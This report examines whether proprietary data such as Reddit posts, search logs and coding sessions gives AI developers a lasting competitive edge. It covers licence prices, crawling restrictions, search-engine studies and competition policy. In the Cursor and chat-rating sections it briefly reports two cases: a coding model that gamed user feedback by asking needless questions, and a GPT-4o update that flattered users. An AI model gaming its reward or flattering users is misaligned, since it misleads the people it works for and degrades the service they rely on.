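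Neither company has published an ablation, but an outsider could get part of the answer by adapting the name test. Since 2023, X has made it harder for other developers to collect its posts. A researcher could blank out names in posts from before and after that change and give the same passages to Grok and its competitors, with search turned off. If exclusive access matters, Grok's lead should be larger on the newer posts. More computing power or better staff would probably help a model with old and new posts alike, so they would be less likely to explain a larger lead on the newer ones. The test would still measure only recall, and Sag's objection would apply to it too.

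## Licence prices and access restrictions

AI developers keep most of their ablations private, but some of the prices they pay for text are public. These prices are evidence of value, because a developer that signs a contract expects to gain at least as much as it pays. If Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, the whole deal is presumably worth at least that much to Google.

An archive could be worth far more to a developer than its licence price. Suppose it is worth $500 million a year to the developer, and licensing it would cost the owner only $5 million. Any price in between would leave both companies better off, and the actual price depends on how well each can bargain. A low price therefore doesn't show that the archive adds little. Nor is a high price evidence that old text is valuable for training, because contracts usually include more than the right to train on it.

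### What Reddit earns from its data

Reddit disclosed its first large data contracts in February 2024, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It had signed them a month earlier, for a total of $203 million over two to three years. The prospectus did not name the buyers, but Google's deal is reportedly worth $60 million a year (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). If Google signed for three years at that price, its contract made up $180 million of the total, leaving $23 million for the others.

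OpenAI signed with Reddit in May 2024, too late to be included in the $203 million, and the companies did not publish a price. OpenAI also became a Reddit advertising partner, and Reddit can build features with OpenAI's models, so the cash payment may be only part of what Reddit receives.

Reddit does not report its licensing income separately. It includes that income in "other revenue", along with premium subscriptions, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*. Other revenue is therefore an upper limit on what all of Reddit's data customers together pay for access. Reddit (2026) put it at $43 million for the second quarter of 2026, and it rose to $48 million in the third. The revenue figures in Rijo's (2026) *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* imply a total of about $165 million for the four quarters to September 2026.

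Annual growth in Reddit's other revenue rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 24% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35% in the third. Fixed yearly fees would not produce that pattern, so Reddit has probably found new customers or sold more to existing ones. In July, Huffman replied "Of course" when asked whether anyone besides Google and OpenAI was buying, and he described an expanding market. Advertising revenue grew even faster, so other revenue fell from about 6% of Reddit's total to about 5% in a year.

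### A price per million tokens

Dividing Google's fee by the amount of text gives a price to compare with the cost of alternatives. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit's archive has 0.6 trillion tokens and grows by 75 billion a year. Reddit's own counts support these estimates, although the estimates looked doubtful beside the numbers of daily posts and comments that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The site has more than 27 billion posts and comments, and it added a billion in the second quarter of 2026. At 21 tokens each, their assumed length for a comment, the archive has 567 billion tokens and is growing by 84 billion a year.

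The price depends on which text the fee is supposed to cover. Dolma's Reddit collection, which the Allen Institute filtered for quality, has about 89 billion tokens:

| Text that one year's fee covers | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole archive | 600 billion | $100 |
| Only the amount that Dolma kept | 89 billion | $670 |
| Only one year's new posts and comments | 84 billion | $710 |

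Delivering the text costs almost nothing compared with Google's fee. In 2023 Reddit began charging app makers $0.24 per 1,000 requests to its API, the channel through which other programs fetch its data. One request can return up to 100 posts or comments, so fetching the whole archive at that rate would cost about $65,000, or 11 cents per million tokens. That price does not include permission to train commercial models. Nearly all of Google's fee must therefore be for this permission and for better access than an ordinary app gets.

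Synthetic text is also much cheaper. The 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia used to rewrite web pages needs about 24 billion calculations per token. If a chip does 200 trillion calculations a second and costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about ten cents. A developer can also train on its existing text a second time, which Chai and Xiong found nearly as good as using new text. So Google is unlikely to be paying $100 per million tokens just for more text. But paying people to write as much as Reddit's users have written would cost a few billion dollars, many times the yearly fee.

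The $60 million fee is tiny next to what Google spends on AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, mostly on servers and data centres, and the fee is about 0.1% of that. This doesn't prove that Google could do without Reddit, because an essential input can be cheap if many companies sell it, as with the screws in an aeroplane. But only Reddit can license new Reddit threads in bulk. If Google could not compete without them, we would expect Reddit to have charged much more, unless Google already had most of what it needed.

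### Training, retrieval and legal safety

On Reddit's July 2026 earnings call, Huffman said customers use its data for training, for post-training "to teach models how to talk", for grounding (basing an answer on documents the model has just retrieved) and as a search index. The contracts' published totals do not show how much customers pay for each use.

Google may have paid Reddit very little for old training text. When it announced the deal in 2024, Google said the deal did not change how it used public, crawlable content, including for training. In other words, Google thought it could already train on Reddit's public pages. The deal gave it access to Reddit's API, which supplies new posts in a structured format.

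Fresh posts are especially useful for retrieval. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new dishwasher leaks needs posts from people who have bought it, and these may be only a week old. A developer can keep a copy of an archive after training on it, but needs continuing access to retrieve new posts. Yearly fees suit retrieval, although a company can also pay for an archive in instalments. Good substitutes may be harder to find for retrieval than for training, because a model can learn to explain repairs from many sites, but only a few may have posts about a particular new machine.

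A licence also protects the buyer from a lawsuit like those Reddit has brought. If a developer thinks it has a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in such a case, it should be willing to pay up to $50 million to avoid the risk, even if the posts would not improve its models.

Google also sends Reddit visitors, who bring in advertising revenue. Huffman told Fischer that the app and logged-in users bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. If that share holds for advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, visitors who were not logged in brought in at most about $170 million. Many of them come from search engines. Google's licence fee is about $15 million a quarter. Even if Google's visitors accounted for only a fifth of the $170 million, they would be worth more than twice the fee. Reddit may therefore have accepted a low fee in 2024 partly because it did not want to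 lose these visitors.

### Are the contracts exclusive?

Reddit licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI within five months of each other, so Google cannot have bought the right to keep them from OpenAI, its best-known competitor in chatbots. The Associated Press also has deals with both companies, and the academic publisher Informa described its 2024 agreement with Microsoft as non-exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found the same pattern across the market.

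Non-exclusive contracts can still put other companies at a disadvantage if the seller blocks free crawling. In July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to turn away crawlers that had no agreement with it. The technology site 404 Media found that Bing and several smaller search engines could no longer show recent Reddit posts, while Google could. Reddit denied that the change was related to its Google contract and said it was talking to other search engines. Whatever the reason, Google had an advantage over the others until they reached their own agreements with Reddit, which small search engines might never be able to afford.

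### The dispute with Google and Reddit's share price

Google increasingly answers questions on its own results page with AI Overviews, summaries that often draw on sites such as Reddit. Fewer people then click through to those sites. PPC Land's *Reddit ad revenue hits 762 million as stock drops* (2026) mentions reports in July 2026 that Reddit was considering whether to keep supplying Google with content. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) also mentions rumours of a break between the companies.

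An analyst on the July call asked Huffman whether Reddit might stop licensing data to Google and OpenAI in 2027. He replied that "the range of outcomes is wide" and that training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews were separate decisions. Another analyst expected the contracts to come up for renewal in early 2027. Besides a higher fee, Reddit's executives want chatbots to name Reddit as the source of an answer and send people to the site, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

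Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July, the day after the call, from $178.07 to $140.67. The Straits Times attributes the fall to investors' disappointment that Reddit had not announced any new data deals. Reddit had about 207 million shares, so it lost about $7.7 billion in market value, equal to about 45 years of other revenue at the second quarter's rate.

The $7.7 billion is not a reliable measure of what investors thought the data was worth, because analysts on the call were also worried about Reddit's number of American users and its visitors from search engines. PPC Land gives these worries as reasons for the initial fall in after-hours trading. The next set of results also suggests that investors cared more about losing visitors than about selling data. In October, Reddit reported that growth in other revenue had sped up to 35%, but warned that its number of daily users could fall by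 more than a tenth. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) notes that the shares fell 29% the next day.

### Prices for news, books and code

Prices for other kinds of text vary widely. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the *Journal*'s owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's services. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins, News Corp's book publisher, offered some of its nonfiction authors a deal in 2024 to license their books to an AI developer, reportedly Microsoft, for three years. The developer would pay $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher.

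The table compares some of these prices with Google's. It assumes that the Times publishes 200 articles a day of 1,000 words each, that a book has 100,000 words, and that buying and scanning a used book costs $15:

| Text | Price | Price per million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| New Reddit posts (Google) | $60 million a year | $710 |
| New Times articles (Amazon) | $20–25 million a year | over $200,000 |
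| HarperCollins book, licensed for three years | $5,000 | $37,500 |
| Used book, bought and scanned | $15 | $110 |

The Times figure overstates the price of training text, because Amazon also gets older articles and can show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa. Even so, the payment is hard to explain by the effect of news on a model's general ability, which Fan and colleagues could barely detect in their ablations. Amazon is more likely paying for current news that it can show to customers without being sued.

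Developers can cheaply buy a copy of a book instead of licensing it, even if the publisher refuses a licence. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. An American judge ruled in 2025 that this was lawful. Reddit threads have no similar second-hand market.

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. Buying and scanning one copy of each at $15 would have cost about $7 million. The $3,000 is better evidence of how much legal safety can be worth than of the market price for training on a book. The settlement dealt with past piracy, for which American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is deliberate, and it gave Anthropic no licence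 for future training.

Much of the best-known code is free, including the GitHub projects in The Stack. Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site, signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024 for undisclosed amounts, even though its users' posts carry an open licence. The two companies were presumably paying for a convenient, up-to-date feed and a good relationship with the site, since copies of the older answers were already available elsewhere.

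### How far the web has closed

Reddit is closing several free routes to its posts. It planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let other programs follow new posts, in November 2026 and to end access to its older public API in March 2027, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). The log-in test it announced in October should also make large-scale copying harder. Reddit told Fischer that most unauthorised scraping targets pages people can see without logging in. But scrapers may still get in through the route Reddit is leaving open for visitors from search engines.

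These measures matter most for new text. Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, according to its prospectus, and now has more than 27 billion. More than a third of the archive is therefore less than three years old. Dolma's copy ends in March 2023, so it contains none of this newer text. At the current rate, a developer that loses access will miss another four billion posts and comments every year.

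Other sites have also been restricting access. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They found that in a single year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. C4 had already been collected, so the restrictions mainly affect new crawls.

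More recent measurements show further growth in blocking, though they count different things. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did so. A developer that respects robots.txt may therefore lose access to reputable news sites much faster than to misinformation sites. The Register reported that 5.6 million websites were blocking OpenAI's training crawler by December 2025, up from 3.3 million in July, but a count of sites does not measure how much useful text they contain.

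A block in robots.txt is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it. Site owners have begun to use stronger methods. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge AI companies each time they fetch a page. ykevinzhang contrasts Pay Per Crawl with flat-fee licences like Reddit's. Charging by the page could help small sites that cannot negotiate a contract, but the price would still depend on whether a developer could get similar text elsewhere.

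Unlike Reddit, X refuses to sell text for training. In June 2025 it changed its developer agreement to forbid using its posts to train or fine-tune foundation models. Its terms of service also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day without permission. At an average of seven tokens per post, that is about $2,100 per million tokens, three times what Google pays for new Reddit text. X presumably chose this sum to deter scrapers, so it is not a market price. Jones and Tonetti's economic model would predict such a ban from a data owner that builds its own AI models.

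### Why the prices were modest

One explanation for Reddit's modest income from data is that developers can replace its text. The ablations are consistent with this for general ability, and so is Anthropic's lead, without a Reddit licence, over developers that have one. X's data also seems replaceable, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still score higher than Grok after X blocked both companies from using its data.

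The alternative explanation is that developers had copied the text before Reddit tried to sell it. There is good evidence for this too, such as the old threads in open corpora and Google's view that it was already free to train on public Reddit pages. A developer that already had a copy would pay little for the archive, however much its models had learned from it. Reddit was also preparing to list its shares when it signed the 2024 contracts, and may have accepted a lower price to show investors that it had a second source of income.

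If Reddit's licence price was low because its text is replaceable, a start-up can build a competitive model without that text. If the price was low because established developers already had copies, a start-up that will not use scraped text may need to buy what its competitors got for free. Reddit could then charge the start-up more than it charges Google, although the start-up would turn to other forums if the price were high enough.

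The two explanations also lead to different predictions about new text. If early copying kept the price down, the price should rise as the copies age and the free routes close. Reddit is presenting its data as scarce. Jen Wong, its chief operating officer, told Fischer that Reddit's collection is "extremely vast and fresh" and that she knew of nothing comparable. A month later, she argued in Euronews' *The taste layer of the internet* (2026) that AI needs humans. The faster growth of other revenue is consistent with a rising price, but it could equally come from more customers paying the same price.

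The renewals due in early 2027 will provide better evidence if Reddit or its customers disclose what the fees cover. A higher fee could reflect more demand for current posts in AI search, or compensation for the visitors that Google no longer sends. A sharp rise in the price of training rights alone, for posts that developers had not already copied, would be much stronger evidence that the text is hard to replace.

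## Studies of search logs, chats and other usage records

The case for uniqueness may be stronger for usage records than for platform text. Anyone who can read a forum thread can copy it, but outsiders cannot crawl Google's search logs, and a copy of those logs would soon be out of date. Usage records can also show whether an answer worked. For example, someone who clicks a link about a leaking dishwasher and does not return to the results has probably found what they needed.

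### The feedback loop

Van Hautte (2024), a start-up co-founder, argued in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* that language models could become a near-monopoly, as search engines had, because users' records improve a product and so attract more users. Van Hautte predicted that companies able to learn from their users would pull ahead by the end of 2024, and named OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta. This was only partly right. Anthropic, which was not on the list, now leads, and Meta is well behind even though its chatbot is in apps that billions of people use.

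Whether the loop gives a company a lasting lead depends on how strong it is. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in 10% more users. Their records improve the product enough to attract another 5%, whose records attract another 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. If each round is r times as large as the one before, the loop multiplies the original gain by

1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, as here, the loop doubles the gain. When r is 0.01, the loop adds about 1% to the gain. When r is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the leader could take the whole market. The value of r depends on how much extra records improve the product and how many people switch because of the improvement, so the loop is weak if either effect is small.

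Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, point out that learning from data does not necessarily create network effects, and that the ones it does create usually lock in customers less than ordinary network effects do. Some learning helps only the user it came from, as when a chatbot remembers which dishwasher somebody owns. This memory gives that person a reason to keep using the chatbot, but it does not make the underlying model more capable.

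In theory, user data can also protect the leader by discouraging investment in its rivals. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small company invents something better, the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors expect this and do not fund the small company, and the leader also innovates less because it faces little threat.

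### Keeping logs for less time

Search engines have learned from clicks for more than two decades, and researchers have measured the benefit in several ways. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied changes that search engines made under pressure from European regulators to store less personal data. Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to three in December 2008, and Bing cut its time from 18 months to six in January 2010. If the older logs had been important, more people should have needed to search again after the cuts. Chiou and Tucker measured how often British users went from one search page to another, and compared these search engines with others that had not changed their policies. They found no detectable effect from either cut, or from Yahoo's decision in 2011 to keep logs for 18 months.

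However, the companies mostly anonymised the old logs. Bing deleted the internet addresses from old searches, but it could presumably still count which links people had clicked. The estimate for Yahoo was also imprecise. The average search site in the data received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine, and the study could have missed an increase of about a quarter of that. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle changes in quality and that they could not study long-term effects. Their result suggests that year-old personal logs add little to recent ones, but it is weaker evidence that a search engine could do without logs.

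### Learning from repeated searches

*Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) uses Yahoo's own logs, which allow a more precise measure of quality. An early draft describes about 80 million searches from July 2010. It counts a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, and compares each query's first 100 searches that month with its last 100.

Search results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people. Schäfer and Sapi found that, for queries that started with a 25% success rate and had 10,000 searches during the month, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if users had relatively long search histories and by 4.8 points if they had short ones. Even the long histories averaged fewer than five searches in the sample. A search engine can use such histories to match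 a user with earlier users who had similar tastes, then show the results they liked. So the same click may be worth more to a company like Google, which can connect it to the person's other activity.

But Yahoo's users were not randomly assigned long or short histories. Frequent users may search for things that are easier for a search engine to learn, which would exaggerate the effect. An earlier paper, *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018), also found some evidence that algorithm quality matters separately from the data.

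### An experiment with a small search engine

Klein's team avoided this problem by changing the amount of data directly. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which sorted a week's queries from April 2020 by popularity:

| Queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
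| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Cliqz ran the same algorithm on 1,000 queries from each group, using between 0.1% and 100% of its click data. People then rated a sample of the results, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing where they came from.

For the three most popular groups of queries, the quality of Cliqz's results was similar to Google's and stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For the two least popular groups, which made up 74% of searches, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Klein and colleagues conclude that small search engines need access to the leader's data to compete, although that access would probably not be enough by itself.

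The way Cliqz removed data may have exaggerated how much that data helps with rare queries. Cliqz reduced each link's count of past clicks in proportion and rounded down, so a link with a single click lost it at every level below 100%. If Cliqz had deleted half the clicks at random, about half of those links would have kept theirs. On the other hand, Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the results even worse. The experiment also used only the data Cliqz had, so it does not show whether Google's logs would have closed the gap.

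### What Google's data would do for Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated what a much larger competitor would gain. They followed 43,991 queries that had not appeared in Bing's logs for a year and measured how the share of people clicking the top result changed as searches accumulated. People may click less on a news story as it gets older, whatever Bing has learned. To remove such effects, they used only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

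Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. The rate therefore keeps rising with more data, but each equal gain requires as many new searches as all the previous ones combined. With Google's data, Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one extra click on the top result for every 77 searches.

The team also ran an experiment with 2,354 people to see how users respond to search quality. A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of those who agreed to try it. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share fell by only an estimated 3.4 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from a nine-point loss to a small gain. Combining the two parts, Allcott and colleagues predict that sharing Google's data would leave its share of American desktop searches at 88.9%. They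 also find that the feedback loop adds only about 1% to the effect of other changes in the market, which corresponds to an r of about 0.01.

Getting people to try Bing had a much larger effect. Of the Google users who were paid to use it for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it. Most people never open Bing, so they would not notice if shared data improved it.

Allcott's team call their analysis of data sharing speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. For instance, they had to extrapolate from new queries to popular ones, and they studied only desktop computers.

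### The disagreement about rare queries

The question now matters in practice because an American court ordered Google in 2025 to share some of its search data. The studies by Klein's and Allcott's teams seem to support opposite advice, but part of the difference comes from the size of the search engine receiving the data. In Bing's logs, 38.7% of searches were for queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year, or about two a week. In the Cliqz data, 74% were for queries that averaged little more than one a week. The two figures are not exactly comparable, but many queries too rare for Cliqz to learn from must be common enough on Bing. Google's logs could therefore have a high marginal value for a new search engine and a low one for Bing.

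The studies disagree less about how much search engines improve with more data. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from one search to 5,000 raises a query's click rate by 6.1 points, and they put Schäfer and Sapi's published estimate at 3 to 5 points. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen studied a Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data to suggest searches. When the engine removed that data for some users, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues.

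Researchers still disagree about whether people choose a search engine because of such differences. Klein's team think that rare queries strongly affect what users expect from a search engine. They note that Bing's market share hardly changed after it added ChatGPT in 2023, and take this as a sign that a better algorithm cannot make up for less data. But the small change in market share fits the explanation from Allcott's team equally well, because people who never use Bing would not have found out that it had improved.

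Some of these researchers have had ties to companies with a stake in the question. Tucker has received research funding from Google, and Matthew Gentzkow, one of Allcott's co-authors, has consulted for Google in litigation. Allcott and two other co-authors used to work at Microsoft Research.

### Training on coding sessions

The clearest evidence on language models comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains the model using data on which suggestions people accept.

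In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer bad suggestions.

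This method needs responses to the current version of the model, so the records become outdated each time Cursor updates it. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting enough responses for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Even if Cursor sold its old logs, a competitor could not use this method with them, because they would show how people responded to a different model.

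Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. According to daily.dev's summary of the results for Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, for example by asking unnecessary questions to delay an edit. Cursor describes the signal from users as noisy, so each update requires a large batch of sessions.

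These product improvements are useful but small, and Cursor has made other gains without relying on live users. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor trained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its editor, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives frontier-level scores on public programming benchmarks. Cursor credits the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods. Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

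Cursor's real sessions may still have helped it design those practice tasks. A developer without its own editor would have to guess more. But Composer is a specialised model. Federico Cassano, who worked on it, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the team cared only about software engineering inside Cursor. Composer's results are therefore weak evidence that coding sessions would improve a model's medical advice or knowledge of history.

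### Training on chats and ratings

Developers want people's chats. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allowed it, and keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. But Claude was already one of the best models for programming by then, even though it had far fewer users than ChatGPT. If chats were the main source of progress, OpenAI should have been well ahead.

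Training on user ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. More ratings of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one.

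### Experts, checked tasks and simulated users

A developer with few users can pay people to do what users do for free. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. However, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the training still relied partly on usage records.

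Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual revenue of Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI labs, at $450 million. That is nearly three times the most Reddit could have earned from all its data customers in the year to September 2026. Experts can write exactly what a developer needs and explain why an answer is wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot. But they cost much more per answer than users, and a developer has to know what to ask them.

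Developers can also offer a free service in exchange for records. Researchers built WildChat, a public dataset from 2024, by giving people free access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. They collected about a million. So chats in general are not hard to obtain, though a million is a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT collects.

For mathematics and code, a developer may not need people's reactions, because a program can check the answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on such problems without first being shown worked examples. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method is much harder to apply to questions such as how to stop a dishwasher leaking, because a computer cannot easily test the repair.

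A model can also simulate a user. To train Kimi K2, Moonshot simulated users with different personalities and had them give tasks to an AI agent, while another model judged the results. This method can produce any number of practice conversations, including rare kinds. But a simulated user can make only the requests its model can generate, so it would not reveal that people had started asking about a fault in a new dishwasher.

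### From ranking links to training a general model

A click log mainly helps a search engine learn which pages suit a particular query or very similar ones, so rare queries are a serious problem for a small search engine. A language model can learn more broadly. Practice at asking sensible questions about one broken appliance may improve its advice about another that appears in none of its training chats. Having few users should therefore be less of a disadvantage for general skills than it was for Cliqz on rare queries. The disadvantage could still be large for facts that a model can only get from its users.

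Search logs also show more clearly than most chats whether an answer helped. If a user returns to the results page and tries another link, the first one probably didn't help, whereas a user who thanks a chatbot for repair advice may not have tried it yet. Code completion is closer to search, because the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion immediately. The search studies are also directly relevant to chatbots that use retrieval, which must rank pages too.

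The estimate of how users respond to quality may carry over least well to language models. Most people in Allcott's experiment used Google by default and had little experience with Bing. A company that pays for millions of tokens of AI-written code is much more likely to compare models and switch when one improves, which would make r larger. But these customers would also switch to a newcomer that had built a better model using experts and checked tasks, so an early lead in users would be less secure.

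For that newcomer, live users may be harder to replace than stored records. Google could hand over copies of its search logs, but Cursor's method for Tab requires people to respond to the model being trained. The newcomer would have to attract those people itself or pay them to take part.

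## Courts and competition authorities on access to data

Judges and regulators usually don't see any developer's ablations when they decide whether data keeps newcomers out of a market, and they get conflicting advice. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argue that data is not a barrier in generative AI and is unlikely to become one. Radsch, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues that the biggest companies hold rivals back by combining several kinds of data.

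### What counts as a barrier to entry

Part of the disagreement is about the word "barrier", which economists have never agreed on how to define. In 1956 Joe Bain defined a barrier as any advantage that let established companies keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. In 1968 George Stigler proposed a narrower definition, a cost that only newcomers must bear.

Suppose training text costs every developer $500 million a year. This could be a barrier to entry under Bain's definition, because few newcomers can raise that much, but not under Stigler's, because established developers pay the same. If established developers instead copied the text for free before websites restricted access, only newcomers pay, and the cost is a barrier under Stigler's definition too.

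Abbott and Marar use a stricter test, counting a cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under the policy meant to fix it. They treat the price of data as an ordinary capital cost, which investors will cover if a newcomer looks promising. They also quote Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer, who point out that companies use data to improve their products and argue that if data is a barrier, so is any improvement an established company makes.

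This test makes sense for deciding whether to intervene, but it combines the question of whether newcomers need the data with the question of whether forcing owners to share it would do more harm than good. If it would, data does not count as a barrier under the test, even when a start-up fails purely for lack of it. So even if Abbott and Marar are right that data is not a barrier in their sense, newcomers may still need it. Their argument about investors also assumes that somebody is willing to sell the data, and nobody is willing to sell X's posts.

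Radsch does not give a formal definition. The argument requires one like Bain's, applied to several markets at once, because Radsch describes an advantage that rivals cannot match by buying a single dataset.

### Newcomers against data-rich companies

The best evidence for Abbott and Marar's view is the success of companies that started without platforms. They note that GPT-4 had a commanding lead in September 2023, but that 17 labs had produced better models by November 2024. Anthropic's later rise above Google and Meta also supports their view. However, GPT-4 was 20 months old by November 2024, so the 17 labs had surpassed an older standard. Far fewer labs can reach the current one, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were near the top in the comparison of released models.

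They also call the market "fiercely competitive", but their own figures show that it is concentrated. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and these three products alone total about 4,130. This does not show that data caused the concentration, since OpenAI owned no large platform when it launched ChatGPT.

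Some of their claims about the availability of data go too far. They write that most popular models, including GPT-3 and Grok, trained entirely on public web data. But the source they cite for Grok also mentions posts from X, which other developers may not use. GPT-3's training data included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI has never fully described.

They add that anyone can scrape the public Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta trains on. An American judge ruled in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out, but users must log in to see much of both sites.

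Their stronger argument is that the right data matters more than the amount. They give the example of a face-recognition system for a large American city, which would work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one race or gender. This is a good reason to doubt that the volume of Facebook posts gives Meta a lead. But if the right data matters more, a company that controls the right data for some task has more power, even if its archive is small.

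### Layers of data

Radsch divides data into four categories: what a company and its users produce, what it licenses, what it collects from the public web, and what its models generate. In Radsch's view, these categories reinforce one another, so a rival that licenses Reddit's archive gets only part of what Google has.

Radsch concedes that exclusive licences between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains true. Radsch is concerned about arrangements that could have a similar effect to exclusivity. Some licences come with cloud computing services or AI credits, which make it harder for a publisher to switch partners. Confidentiality clauses stop publishers from comparing prices. Google and Microsoft can also promise to cover their business customers' copyright liabilities, which a small developer usually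 can't afford to do.

These are plausible ways to strengthen a large company, but Radsch does not measure how much any of them improves a model or reduces competition. The theory is also hard to test because so many assets count as layers. If it predicts anything about model quality, it predicts that Google should stay ahead, but Google's rank has risen and fallen while its layers stayed the same. Radsch could reply that the advantage lies in distribution and earnings, where Google is much harder to catch. If so, the data itself would explain less of the advantage.

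### What competition authorities found

In its first report on foundation models, published in September 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that developers had trained them mostly on public data. It warned that smaller developers could struggle if proprietary data became more important. Abbott and Marar cite the CMA's reports as evidence that developers can choose among open and commercial datasets. But the CMA was more worried in its April 2024 update. It had found over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. One of its three main concerns was that companies controlling important inputs might withhold them from competitors.

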